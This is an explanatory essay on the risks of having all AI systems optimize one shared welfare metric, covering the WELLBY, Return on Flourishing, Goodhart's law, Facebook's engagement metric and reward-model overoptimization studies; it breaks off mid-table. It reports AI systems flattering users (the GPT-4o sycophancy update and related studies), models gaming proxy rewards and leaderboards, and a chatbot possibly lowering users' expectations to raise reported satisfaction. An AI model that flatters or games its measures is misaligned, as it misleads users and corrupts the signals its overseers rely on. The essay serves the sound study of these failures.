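# Risks of every AI system optimizing one shared welfare metric

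## What a shared welfare metric for AI would be

A welfare metric is a number, or a small set of numbers, that represents how well people's lives are going. Economists and charities already use such numbers to compare policies and programs. With a shared welfare metric for artificial intelligence (AI), developers would build every AI system to raise the same number, whether the system tutors children, sorts job applications or recommends videos. Nobody has set this up, but the idea has advocates, and companies already train and rank their models in ways that resemble parts of it.

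Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026) complain in *Optimising for Flourishing* that most AI systems optimize adoption, engagement, productivity or financial return, which are at best means to a good life. The appeal of a shared welfare metric is that, if people could define a good life, they could have AI systems optimize for that instead.

Welfare cannot be measured directly, however, so people have to use proxies, which are measurable quantities that stand in for it. Answers to a survey question about life satisfaction are one proxy. Sickness absence at work is another, but proxies can be hard to interpret. Ruan and colleagues note that absence can rise because conditions have got worse or because workers have gained better access to care.

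Whether a measure is a target or an audit measure depends on how people use it. It is a target if developers train, instruct or reward a system to raise it. It is an audit measure if outsiders use it to judge a system and nobody optimizes the system to raise it. Suppose a university surveys a chatbot's users about loneliness every month, and the company behind the chatbot never trains on the answers. The survey is then an audit measure. Even if the questions stay the same, the survey becomes a target once the company starts rewarding its model for lower loneliness scores.

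Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, describes that change of role. Once a measure becomes a target, it tends to lose its link to what it measured. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) quotes both the popular version, in which such a measure "ceases to be a good measure", and Goodhart's own more cautious wording, in which a statistical regularity will "tend to collapse" under pressure for control. Goodhart's wording is better because it leaves open how fast and how far the link decays, which depends on the particular proxy and the pressure applied to it.

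The last term, monoculture, comes from farming, where a farmer who plants a single crop can lose everything to a single pest. Here it means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, model or score, while polyculture means that they rely on different ones. A shared welfare metric would be such a score, so a hundred companies could run quite different models and still form a monoculture if all the models optimized it. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) warn against using the farming analogy to settle whether monoculture is dangerous, and conclude that critics have overstated the danger.

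### One question, one number: the WELLBY

Philosophers disagree about what wellbeing is, so anyone who proposes a welfare metric has to take a position. *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing*, by Joel Lehman and Amanda Ngo in The Gradient, surveys the theories and finds no consensus. Hedonists identify wellbeing with pleasure and the absence of suffering, desire theorists with people getting what they want, and some psychologists with meeting needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness. Lehman and Ngo do not regard the disagreement as fatal, since people have always pursued good lives without a settled theory. But an optimizer, unlike a person, needs a number, so whoever supplies it cannot leave the question open.

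The simplest candidate leaves the verdict to the people whose lives are in question. Researchers ask them how satisfied they are with their lives, on a scale from 0 to 10. One WELLBY (the name is short for wellbeing-adjusted life year) is a one-point change in that answer, for one person, for one year. The calculation, as the Happier Lives Institute's *What is a WELLBY?* gives it, is a plain multiplication:

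WELLBYs = change in life satisfaction × years × people

Someone who goes from 5 to 6 and stays there for a year has gained one WELLBY.

Real effects fade, so the change usually has to be averaged over time. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal*, a manual for British civil servants, gives the example of a hypothetical group support program that costs £550 a person. Life satisfaction rises by 0.7 points during the 12-week program and stays 0.5 points up afterwards. Counting 12 weeks as three months, the average over the first year is (3 × 0.7 + 9 × 0.5) / 12 = 0.55. Each participant gains 0.55 WELLBYs, so each WELLBY costs £550 / 0.55 = £1,000. An alternative program in the same example costs £2,000 a person and £3,158 per WELLBY, which makes it worse value.

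That multiplication involves several implicit ethical judgments, all of them defensible. A rise from 2 to 3 counts for as much as a rise from 8 to 9, and one point for ten people over one year counts for as much as one point for one person over ten years.

The WELLBY's one real advantage over competing metrics is that respondents weigh the parts of their lives themselves when they pick a number, so nobody at a ministry or an AI company has to decide how much health matters compared with friendship. But the number doesn't show how each part contributed to it. Ruan and colleagues object that a summary of life satisfaction gives little warning when one part of life is getting worse. For example, a person's answer can stay at 7 while a better income offsets the loss of friends.

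The WELLBY leaves out children. A briefing from the Centre for Economic Performance at the London School of Economics, where researchers developed the measure, reports that the method works for adults but has had no counterpart for children. Isaac Parkes, a researcher there, has proposed one. Until such a measure is in use, an AI tutor that maximized WELLBYs would count its pupils' welfare only through its effect on the satisfaction of the adults around them.

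The British government also values one WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices when it appraises policies. The OECD's *The WELLBY Well‑being Valuation Method in the United Kingdom* reports this figure as the midpoint of a range from £10,000 to £16,000. The valuation lets analysts compare a gain in life satisfaction with the cost of a road.

### Six dimensions: Return on Flourishing

In August 2026 Ruan and colleagues, two of them at Harvard's Human Flourishing Program and one at the consulting firm WTW, published a proposal with AI expressly in mind. They divide flourishing into six dimensions: physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being. Surveys would supply part of the data for each dimension, and records such as healthcare use, unemployment figures or air quality would supply the rest. A weighted sum then turns the six scores into one:

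F = ω₁PW + ω₂EW + ω₃FW + ω₄RW + ω₅SW + ω₆PLW

Each pair or trio of letters is the score on one dimension, in the order just given, and each ω is that dimension's weight. The six weights add up to 1. The paper also uses ω for the weight each person or group gets when it combines individual scores into a total for society, which lets designers count gains to the worse-off more heavily. Anyone using the formula would therefore have to choose two sets of weights, one for the dimensions and one for people or groups.

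From F the proposal derives a measure of value for money, Return on Flourishing:

RoF = ΔF / C

Here ΔF is the change in flourishing and C is the cost in resources. Suppose one AI tool raises F by 0.2 for £1 million and another raises it by 0.3 for £3 million. Their returns, ΔF/C, are 0.2 and 0.1 per £1 million. As with return on investment, the cheaper tool ranks higher even though the more expensive one does more good in total.

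The harder part is ΔF, which the formula defines as flourishing at the end of a period minus flourishing at the start. In the paper's own model, F depends on institutions and outside conditions as well as AI, so a plain before-and-after difference would credit an AI system with an economic recovery that happened in the same year. Ruan and colleagues therefore call for a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. They sketch a trial in which a firm with about 2,000 affected jobs staggers the rollout over twelve months so that late adopters can serve as a comparison group. An evaluator with a year available can run such a trial, but it is much less clear how a system that updates its behavior every day could make the same comparison.

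The proposal then moves from judging AI systems to steering them. An ordinary system maximizes Π, which stands for profit, engagement, efficiency or output. The authors would have it maximize

R = αΠ + βF

where α and β set the balance between the old goal and flourishing. In a "post-AGI" economy, one in which artificial general intelligence has made production abundant, they expect β to approach 1, and flourishing becomes the dominant objective. The equation does not quite deliver this by itself. The paper gives no path for α, and Π and F come in different units. If Π is in dollars and F runs from 0 to 10, a β of 1 would leave flourishing with next to no influence unless α became very small. The intention is clear enough, but the mathematics still needs someone to fix the scales.

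The paper says that flourishing should be embedded directly in the objective functions of economic and technological systems, which sounds like a target to optimize. It also says that Return on Flourishing is not "a ready-made universal reward function", that nobody has calibrated the weights or tested the framework in a field trial, and that it should serve as a decision aid with guardrails. These guardrails include floors, which are minimum levels that may not be traded away for gains on other dimensions. The two positions are hard to reconcile, but on a charitable reading, the paper offers the metric as an audit measure now and hopes it can become a target later.

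### Weights are exchange rates

The weights in a weighted sum fix the rate at which one good trades for another, which users can easily overlook. For example, a monitoring system for elderly people living alone catches illness early but also gives relatives a reason to visit less often. If it adds 2 points of health and removes 1 point of relationships, on scales from 0 to 10, and leaves the other four dimensions unchanged, F changes by two times the health weight minus the relationship weight.

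| Weight on health | Weight on relationships | Change in F | Compared with doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 − 0.10 = +0.50 | Better |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 − 0.20 = 0 | Equal |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 − 0.30 = −0.10 | Worse |

The monitoring system has the same effects in every row, but the differences in weights change it from clearly worth having to not worth having. Dividing the relationship weight by the health weight gives the number of health points needed to offset the loss of one relationship point. That number is one third in the top row and three in the bottom row. The monitoring system adds two health points for each relationship point lost, so it is worth having where the number needed is below two and not worth having where it is above two.

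Changing the units, which looks like a clerical choice, can also reverse the ranking, even if the weights stay the same. If the designers kept the weights of the top row but scored relationships from 0 to 100, the same loss would be 10 points, and the change in F would be 0.60 − 1.00 = −0.40.

The price also stays the same however little of a good remains. In a weighted sum, the last point of someone's social life costs exactly what the first one did. (Floors and other ways of averaging exist to prevent such trades.)

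AI developers already know this problem from training models, where the reward usually combines several signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the choice of signals and their relative weights shape how a model behaves. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and fuel their anger. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Nobody had decided to give honesty less weight relative to pleasing people, but adding new signals had that effect. The company's automated tests and its trial with a small group of users both looked good, though a few expert testers felt that something was off. OpenAI released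 the model and withdrew it within days.

In that case, only one model from one company had the odd exchange rate. Under a shared metric, every system that used it would have the same rates. The tutor, the hiring tool and the monitoring system would all weigh relationships against health in the same way, and a person who disagreed with that weighting could not avoid it by changing providers.

Every system would also inherit the metric's gaps. A good that the designers leave out has a weight of zero, so an optimizer may give up any amount of it for the smallest gain in something the metric counts. Lehman and Ngo give the example of a wellbeing measure that omits autonomy. A system that optimized it might make people happier by making their decisions for them. *Optimising for Flourishing* does not include autonomy among its six dimensions. Autonomy appears only in the indicators and definitions,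 as "moral agency" under spiritual well-being and as economic choice under financial well-being. The proposal also drops the heading for character from the older survey framework it builds on and adds one for the planet. Both lists are reasonable, but a system built to raise one would behave differently from a system built to raise the other.

### How systems come to share a metric

The most literal way to share a metric is to write the same objective into every system. A regulator could require the term βF in every reward function, or the large developers could agree on it among themselves. All systems would then share the same weights, units and omissions. No such requirement or agreement is in force, and developers set their own aims. OpenAI, for instance, says in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having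 done what they came for. It says it also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. Return visits are a proxy too, since people return both to things that help them and to things they use compulsively.

Systems can also share a metric without any such agreement if developers train them on the same kind of signal, most obviously human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of what they prefer. Each company collects its own comparisons, but they all ask people much the same question. If people generally favor answers that flatter them, models from different companies are likely to learn to flatter.

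AI assistants do flatter their users, which researchers call sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) collects the evidence. One earlier study found sycophancy in all five assistants it tested. Another tested 11 models and found that in 48% of cases they affirmed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took, and that datasets of human preferences rewarded this sort of behavior. A third, with 17 models, reported that alignment training amplified sycophancy, while greater scale and training for reasoning made models more resistant to it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) offers a mechanism in which flaws in human feedback bias the reward toward agreement, and the size of that bias predicts which way the model drifts.

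*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, November 2026) found that most of the sycophancy in three open models was there before preference training began, which complicates the idea that one shared signal produced one shared flaw. The models' makers had published a checkpoint after each stage of training, and the study ran three sycophancy tests on every checkpoint. After the stage before preference training, in which a model imitates example answers, each model already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score it would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four.

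The models in that test are small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and they learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, not from the clicks of a live audience. The result therefore does not refute OpenAI's account of its own mishap. It does mean that a flaw shared by many models is not enough to infer a common reward, since similar text and similar example answers could also cause it. This arguably makes the problem of a shared metric worse, because systems can pick up a common bias from material that nobody thought of as a target.

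Finally, developers can optimize for the same public score. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where anyone can type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a ranking. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that by June 2026 every major AI laboratory was using the site, and that the site's paid evaluations were bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year. Companies that train their models differently can still all use this score to choose which version to release and advertise.

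Singh and colleagues examined records of 2 million Arena contests and found that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. If 27 equally good models each received a score with independent, normally distributed error, the highest score would on average be about two standard deviations above the models' true level. Companies can also train their models to do well on Arena. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test set of Arena-style questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Some of that gain may be real improvement at the kind of request people bring to the site, but the researchers think much of it is overfitting to the site. Several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

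Approval and Arena votes are the closest existing thing to a number that the whole industry tries to raise, but neither is a welfare metric. Both record which answer someone liked at the moment of reading it. No large population of AI systems is training on an actual welfare metric. The WELLBY is an official unit, but for appraising policies. Several tests already measure what chatbots do to people. HumaneBench, described in Digital Watch's *New benchmark tests chatbot impact on well-being*, tested 15 models on 800 prompts about matters such as body image and unhealthy attachment. The Flourishing AI Benchmark scored 28 models on seven dimensions. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* deliberately sets no single weighting. Developers are free to ignore all of these tests, and no single welfare metric governs AI systems today.

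## How optimizing a proxy separates it from welfare

A metric may be a decent guide to welfare before developers build an AI system to raise it, since people who report high life satisfaction do tend to have better lives. But optimization selects cases with very high scores, where the score is unusually likely to be wrong. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind this: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Several often operate at once.

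### Four mechanisms

Suppose a city asks an AI system to pick the best of 1,000 community programs using life satisfaction surveys from their pilots. The program with the highest score is probably good, but it probably also got lucky. For example, its survey may have gone out in a sunny week. Choosing the highest score therefore selects for luck as well as quality. This is the regressional mechanism, and it affects every imperfect proxy.

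In the extremal mechanism, a pattern that holds in the ordinary range fails outside it. People who see friends for ten hours a week may be happier than people who see them for two, but a system that filled eighty hours of everyone's week with company would be relying on that pattern far beyond the range where anyone had observed it. The measuring instrument can also fail at the extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low in winds stronger than their makers planned for. A scale from 0 to 10 likewise cannot register improvement for someone who already answers 10.

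A causal failure occurs when the system changes a proxy that correlates with welfare but doesn't cause it. For example, cheerful people tend to write cheerful messages, so wording can serve as a proxy for mood. If a writing assistant suggests cheerful wording to everyone, their messages become more cheerful without improving their moods.

Adversarial failures involve other people with their own aims. If the city pays program operators for each WELLBY, an operator can coach participants before the survey or enroll people who have just divorced, many of whom would have recovered anyway.

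*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the regressional mechanism is only the irreducible error of any imperfect proxy, and that Goodhart's law should be about things going unexpectedly wrong. The objection has some force, because although the lucky program's score overstates its benefit, the city still did better by choosing it than by choosing at random. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likewise treats the regressional mechanism as the easiest to beat and advises "just use Bayes", which here means discounting each score according to how noisy it is. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate because the behavior changes abruptly as optimization gets stronger.

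### The cost of noise alone

To derive the discount, let W be a program's true effect on welfare, e the error, and S = W + e the score. Suppose that W and e are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and variances σ_W² and σ_e². We want to find E[W | S = s], the welfare the city should expect from a program with score s.

The trick is to find the number k that makes W − kS uncorrelated with S. The covariance of W and S is σ_W², because the error is independent of W, and the variance of S is σ_W² + σ_e². So

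Cov(W − kS, S) = σ_W² − k(σ_W² + σ_e²)

This is zero when k = σ_W² / (σ_W² + σ_e²). Since W and S are jointly normal, W − kS is then independent of S as well as uncorrelated with it. Knowing the score therefore reveals nothing about W − kS, which has mean zero, and it follows that

E[W | S = s] = s · σ_W² / (σ_W² + σ_e²)

When welfare and error have equal variances, the fraction is one half. A program that scores 4 points above average should then have welfare 2 points above average, and the other 2 points are error. If both variances are 1, the top scorer among 10 programs will on average score about 2.2 points above average and have welfare 1.1 points above average. For the top scorer among 1,000, the figures are about 4.6 and 2.3. Choosing from the larger group roughly doubles both the welfare gain and the amount by which the score overstates it.

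The discount changes the city's choice only if some scores are noisier than others. Suppose σ_W² is 1. A program that scores 4 in a tiny pilot with error variance 3 has an expected effect of 1.0. One that scores 2 in a large trial with error variance 0.25 has an expected effect of 1.6, so the city should pick it despite its lower score.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove a version of this formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and note that if this sort of noise were the only problem, the true goal would always rise with the proxy. A fall in the true goal must therefore have another cause.

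### Why the tails decide how bad it gets

In a normal distribution, extreme errors are very rare. Suppose instead that true welfare under each option lies between 0 and 10, and that one record in 10,000 contains a data fault that adds a random amount, up to 1,000 points, to the measured score. Someone who compares ten options will almost never encounter a fault and will pick a good option. A system that compares a million options will encounter about a hundred faults and choose an option with one of the largest. Because the faults are unrelated to welfare, that option will on average be no better than one chosen at random.

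El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, formalize this intuition in theorems. They model the measure as the goal plus an independent error, keep only the top fraction of options by the measure, and examine how the correlation between measure and goal within that fraction changes as it shrinks. In the weak form of Goodhart's law, the correlation disappears and further optimization is useless, while in the strong form it turns negative and further optimization does harm.

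Which form applies depends on the tail of the error distribution, or how quickly large errors become rare. When the goal and the errors are both normally distributed, the correlation fades, but extremely slowly. When the goal is bounded and the errors are exponentially distributed, which gives them a somewhat thicker tail, the correlation eventually reaches exactly zero and the expected goal stays flat from there. The strong form occurs when the errors follow a power law and their tail is thicker than the goal's. Power-law tails are so thick that enormous values keep turning up in large samples.

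El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw from this a rough limit on how selective to be when the errors have thick tails. If ρ is the correlation between the measure and the goal across all options, choosing a top-scoring fraction smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1) can backfire. For a correlation of 0.9, which would be excellent for a survey measure, the limit is about half of the options. For 0.99 it is 14%, and choosing the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995.

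As long as the error is independent of welfare, the worst that can happen is a return to the average. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence. For a normally distributed goal G and error, with variances a and b and covariance c, they show that the expected goal among options whose measure M exceeds a high threshold m is approximately

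E[G | M > m] ≈ m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

When c = 0, the fraction is the same as in the formula above. If a is 2 and b is 1, the fraction is 0.67 for c = 0, 0.63 for c = 0.5 and 0.75 for c = −0.5. Dependence changes the size of the discount, but welfare keeps rising. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this outcome benign, even though the correlation among top scorers still fades to zero. They assume that the goal varies more than the error. Without that assumption the fraction can be negative, but then higher scores would have predicted lower welfare from the start.

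The other case is much worse, because the error tends to be larger where the goal is lower. Something similar could happen if a regulator ranked care homes by residents' reported satisfaction and the residents of the worst homes were the most afraid to complain. In the model, the goal has an exponential distribution and the error has a power-law distribution. As the threshold m rises, the expected value of the goal falls toward zero, the lowest value it can take, in proportion to 1/m^(k−1), where a higher k means the error has a thinner tail. With k = 3, doubling the threshold cuts the expected value to a quarter. Oddly, thinner tails make the fall faster here, so designers of a welfare metric would need to know whose scores the errors inflate as well as how common large errors are, and they rarely know whose scores are inflated.

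### Leaving something out

A welfare metric can also omit something people value, such as autonomy, even if it accurately measures everything it includes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) that, under certain conditions, optimizing such a metric eventually leaves people worse off.

In their model, people care about several attributes of the world and are better off with more of any of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, so once those resources are fully used, raising one attribute requires lowering another. The designers give the system a fixed proxy that covers only some of the attributes, and the system maximizes it.

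If this process converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the system could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to raise something in the proxy, so the process would not have converged. How much this matters depends on how bad the minimum is. The main theorem is that the system will eventually push people's total utility below any given level, provided that the omitted attribute can fall far enough and that feasible gains elsewhere cannot keep making up for the loss.

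Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a social media feed that has four attributes: ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community wellbeing. Total utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. The table shows one possible path, with a minimum of zero for each attribute.

| Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Community wellbeing | Proxy | Total utility |
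|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The proxy and total utility rise together at first, so early results would look good. Between the last two rows, the proxy rises by about 0.1 while total utility falls by about 1.9.

The assumptions are open to dispute. Real goods often support each other, as when better health makes it easier to see friends, and people can change a proxy that is going wrong. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that updating the proxy at intervals can keep the system useful. The theorem is best read as a warning about optimizing a fixed metric without stopping.

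### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook had already tried something close to the feed in that example. In January 2018 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the News Feed would favor posts from friends and family. He cited research showing that using social media to connect with people we care about "can be good for our well-being" (GBH, 2018). He also changed the product teams' goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them have more "meaningful social interactions" (Fortune, 2018).

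Facebook then had to turn "meaningful" into points. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal report based on internal documents, lists one point for a like, five for a reaction and 30 for a significant comment, with multipliers that depended on how the people were connected. CBS News' *Liberals to "Moscow Mitch," conservatives to QAnon* gives slightly different values, with 15 points for an ordinary comment. On either scale, a furious comment could outweigh a dozen likes. Users who commented to complain about a post did not know that the algorithm would count this as interest and show them similar posts.

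The metric achieved part of what Facebook wanted. Time on the platform declined, as Zuckerberg had said it would, and the fall in comments slowed. According to one internal memo, users found content from close connections more meaningful than that from distant acquaintances. But when Facebook's data scientists surveyed users in the summer of 2018, many felt that their feeds had got worse. Publishers and political parties had also adapted to the change. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative as a result. In December 2019 a Facebook researcher wrote that the stated goal had been to increase wellbeing, yet many things that generated engagement left users "divided and depressed".

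Facebook did fix some of this. It cut the weight of the "angry" reaction from five points to 1.5, and then to zero in September 2020. But its staff also proposed to stop boosting posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg would not launch that change broadly if it materially lowered the metric, which made the proxy a reason to reject fixes to itself.

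The company replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed, and that its ranking could not have caused them. It also made the change for a commercial reason, fearing that users were drifting away, so the metric was never purely about welfare. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026), an independent analysis, supports the account of what the metric selected for. It examined three changes to the feed and found that the 2018 change altered the feed's composition the most. That change removed much of the non-political content that drew little engagement, while political content probably survived because controversy produces the interactions that Facebook was rewarding.

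None of this evidence measures how the metric affected users' welfare. *Meta shut down an internal study*, by Jacobs, uses court filings to describe the closest evidence, a 2020 experiment in which people who left Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta, Facebook's parent company, says it abandoned the study because its method was flawed. The experiment also compared using Facebook with not using it, so it cannot isolate the 2018 metric's effect.

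### Changing the respondent

A metric built on survey answers avoids Facebook's problem of inferring wellbeing from clicks and comments, but it can still rise when people's lives haven't improved. How satisfied people say they are depends both on how their lives are going and on what they compare them with. A lonely man may report the same gain in satisfaction whether he has made a friend or stopped expecting to have any. An AI system that talks with him every day can influence both his friendships and his expectations, and lowering his expectations may be much easier than helping him find a friend.

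In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, this is a causal failure, because the man's answer depends on his standard as well as his life, and the system acts on the standard. Proxies that don't rely on self-report avoid this failure. An air quality reading, for instance, doesn't depend on what residents have come to expect.

A designer cannot simply forbid systems from changing people's standards, because some of those changes benefit people. A therapist may help a perfectionist to be content with an ordinary career, and most people would call that an improvement. Theories of wellbeing disagree about harder cases. If the lonely man really feels better, a hedonist must count that as a gain, but a desire theorist can object that giving up on a wish is different from fulfilling it. The survey score does not distinguish between these cases.

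El-Mhamdi and Hoang find the strong form of Goodhart's law even in a very simple simulation, where a recommendation algorithm's suggestions change what a user likes. They conclude that tests on a fixed dataset are inadequate because the data does not react to the algorithm. Researchers call feedback of this kind between an algorithm and its surroundings performativity. Maier, Maier and David expect it to intensify as AI systems gain more power to change their surroundings (*Take Goodhart Seriously*, 2025).

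*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best experimental evidence that chatbots can change how people rate their own lives. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged users, or no chatbot at all. For three weeks, those with a chatbot talked to it every other day about personal matters such as relationships and careers.

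By the end, the sycophantic group was less satisfied with its real-world social interactions than the neutral group, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale. The two groups did not differ measurably in how much time they spent with other people or how well understood they felt by them. But the gap between feeling understood by people and feeling understood by the chatbot was smaller in the sycophantic group, at 0.13 points against 0.56 in the neutral group. In the researchers' statistical analysis, this smaller gap accounted for 41% of the drop in satisfaction. They suggest that effortless understanding from AI can raise the standard by which people judge their human relationships.

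The difference of 0.19 points is small, and the researchers had preregistered the measure only as exploratory. They also considered another explanation, that flattery had made people think less of the friends and relatives they were complaining about. In a separate study of 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make participants blame the other person more.

In this trial, people's standards apparently rose and their reported satisfaction fell. A system built to raise reported satisfaction would aim for the opposite. Nobody has yet tested whether a chatbot could lower standards and raise satisfaction, but the trial suggests that a chatbot can change them.

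The trial also shows that the designers' choice of question can change which chatbot scores better. Right after each conversation, users of the sycophantic chatbot felt better and rated the conversation as more helpful than users of the neutral one did. A developer would choose flattery when optimizing those ratings, but not when optimizing users' satisfaction with their social lives. Letting users choose would not favor the neutral chatbot either. In another of the team's studies, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one.

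Questions about loneliness have a similar gap. Ruan and colleagues worry that a chatbot could erode its users' social skills without making them feel lonely in the short term. A loneliness score would then look fine while users were losing the ability to make friends.

### What happens under increasing pressure

Researchers can study what happens when an AI system optimizes a proxy harder and harder by experimenting with reward models, which are trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. A reward model is a proxy for human judgment, and developers train chatbots to score well on it. Nobody can yet run a similar experiment on a whole population's welfare.

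Gao and colleagues ran the classic experiment in 2022. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used those labels to train smaller proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model using only a proxy's scores and tracked how the gold model scored its answers. In one method, called best-of-n, the language model writes n answers and the researchers keep the one the proxy scores highest.

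The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy's own score kept going up. For best-of-n, the results fit a simple curve:

R(d) = d(α − βd)

R is the gain in the gold score. The distance d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the optimized model's answers have moved from the original model's. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to zero at twice that distance, d = α/β. Larger proxies and more data made the fall milder. Since normally distributed noise cannot produce a fall, Gao and colleagues concluded that the cause was either errors with a different distribution or another of the four mechanisms.

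In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (September 2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias worked out how much more data would help. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Doubling √(log M) means raising M to the fourth power, so a developer who started with 600 comparisons would need about 130 billion. For the smallest proxy, a curve in log M, which also grows slowly, fits almost as well. Their theory also implies that the divergence should grow only with log M, because optimizing further risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

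*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found that a more accurate proxy can be a worse target. The researchers trained AI judges to compare short stories. Some judges reasoned in writing before giving a verdict, and others gave only the verdict. On a fixed set of stories, the reasoning judges agreed more often with the gold model, the study's standard for quality. But when the researchers used the judges to train story-writing models, the verdict-only judges led to higher peak quality in seven of eight matched comparisons. One model trained by a reasoning judge rose to a gold Elo rating of 803 and then fell to 501. By that point, a model trained by an untuned and less accurate version of the same judge was at 542.

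The two kinds of judge also differed in their training method, and a smaller follow-up with another gold model was inconclusive, so the result does not count against written reasoning itself. But it is relevant to how people might approve a welfare metric. They would naturally test candidate metrics on lives already known to be going well or badly, then choose the most accurate one. This test shows how well a metric works for auditing, but not how well it would work as a target, because that depends on cases the optimizer has not yet created.

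### How far is too far

A defender of welfare metrics can reply that most of these examples begin with an improvement. The gold score and the total utility in the feed example both rose before they fell. Mild optimization of a well-correlated proxy usually helps, and the alternative is often to optimize something worse, such as time on the app.

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) offer some evidence that optimizing a proxy can eventually reduce the true reward. They generated many small simulated environments, paired each true reward with a series of imperfect proxies, and increased the optimization step by step. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true reward ended below its earlier peak. In the rest, optimizing the proxy fully did no worse than stopping early. The size of that majority is reassuring, but it comes from toy environments with randomly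 generated rewards, so it is weak evidence of how often a welfare metric would fail.

In all the models, modest optimization should raise both the proxy and welfare if the two are positively correlated among the available options. Welfare keeps rising under further optimization, though more slowly than the metric suggests, if large errors are rare and do not cluster where welfare is low, and if the proxy omits nothing that people would badly miss. Once any of these conditions fails, the models' results differ, and expected welfare may level off, fall back to the average or drop to its minimum.

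Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can predict the point at which further optimization of a proxy starts to do harm, and they call for a limit on how far developers optimize general-purpose systems. Their claim about prediction is slightly too strong in general, since Aouad and colleagues tie the safe amount of optimization to the amount of data, and Karwowski and colleagues prove that a particular stopping rule avoids the fall in true reward. But the stopping rule needs a bound on how far the proxy is from the true reward, and the data rule assumes comparisons that reflect the true goal, at least on average. In the reward-model experiments, the researchers could see the peak because they had the gold model's score. Human welfare has no gold score, and the usual substitute is another survey, which a system may also have learned to influence.

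## How shared errors add up across systems

Every failure described so far could happen to a single AI system with its own metric. When many systems share a metric, their errors are also less likely to cancel out. With different metrics, one tutoring system might push children too hard and another not hard enough, so a parent who consulted both would get a better idea of how much homework is reasonable. If both systems optimize the same metric, the parent is more likely to get the same mistake twice.

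### Averaging similar errors

Suppose N systems each estimate how much a new bus route would improve life in a town, and the council averages their estimates. Each system's error has mean zero and variance σ², and the errors of any two systems have correlation ρ, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if every system makes the same error.

The variance of the average error combines N variances of size σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of size ρσ²:

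[Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

Adding systems shrinks (1 − ρ)/N but leaves ρ alone, so the variance never falls below ρσ². The average of n independent systems would have a variance of σ²/n. Setting this equal to the expression above and solving for n gives the effective number of independent systems:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

| Correlation ρ | What 10 systems are worth | What 100 systems are worth | Upper limit |
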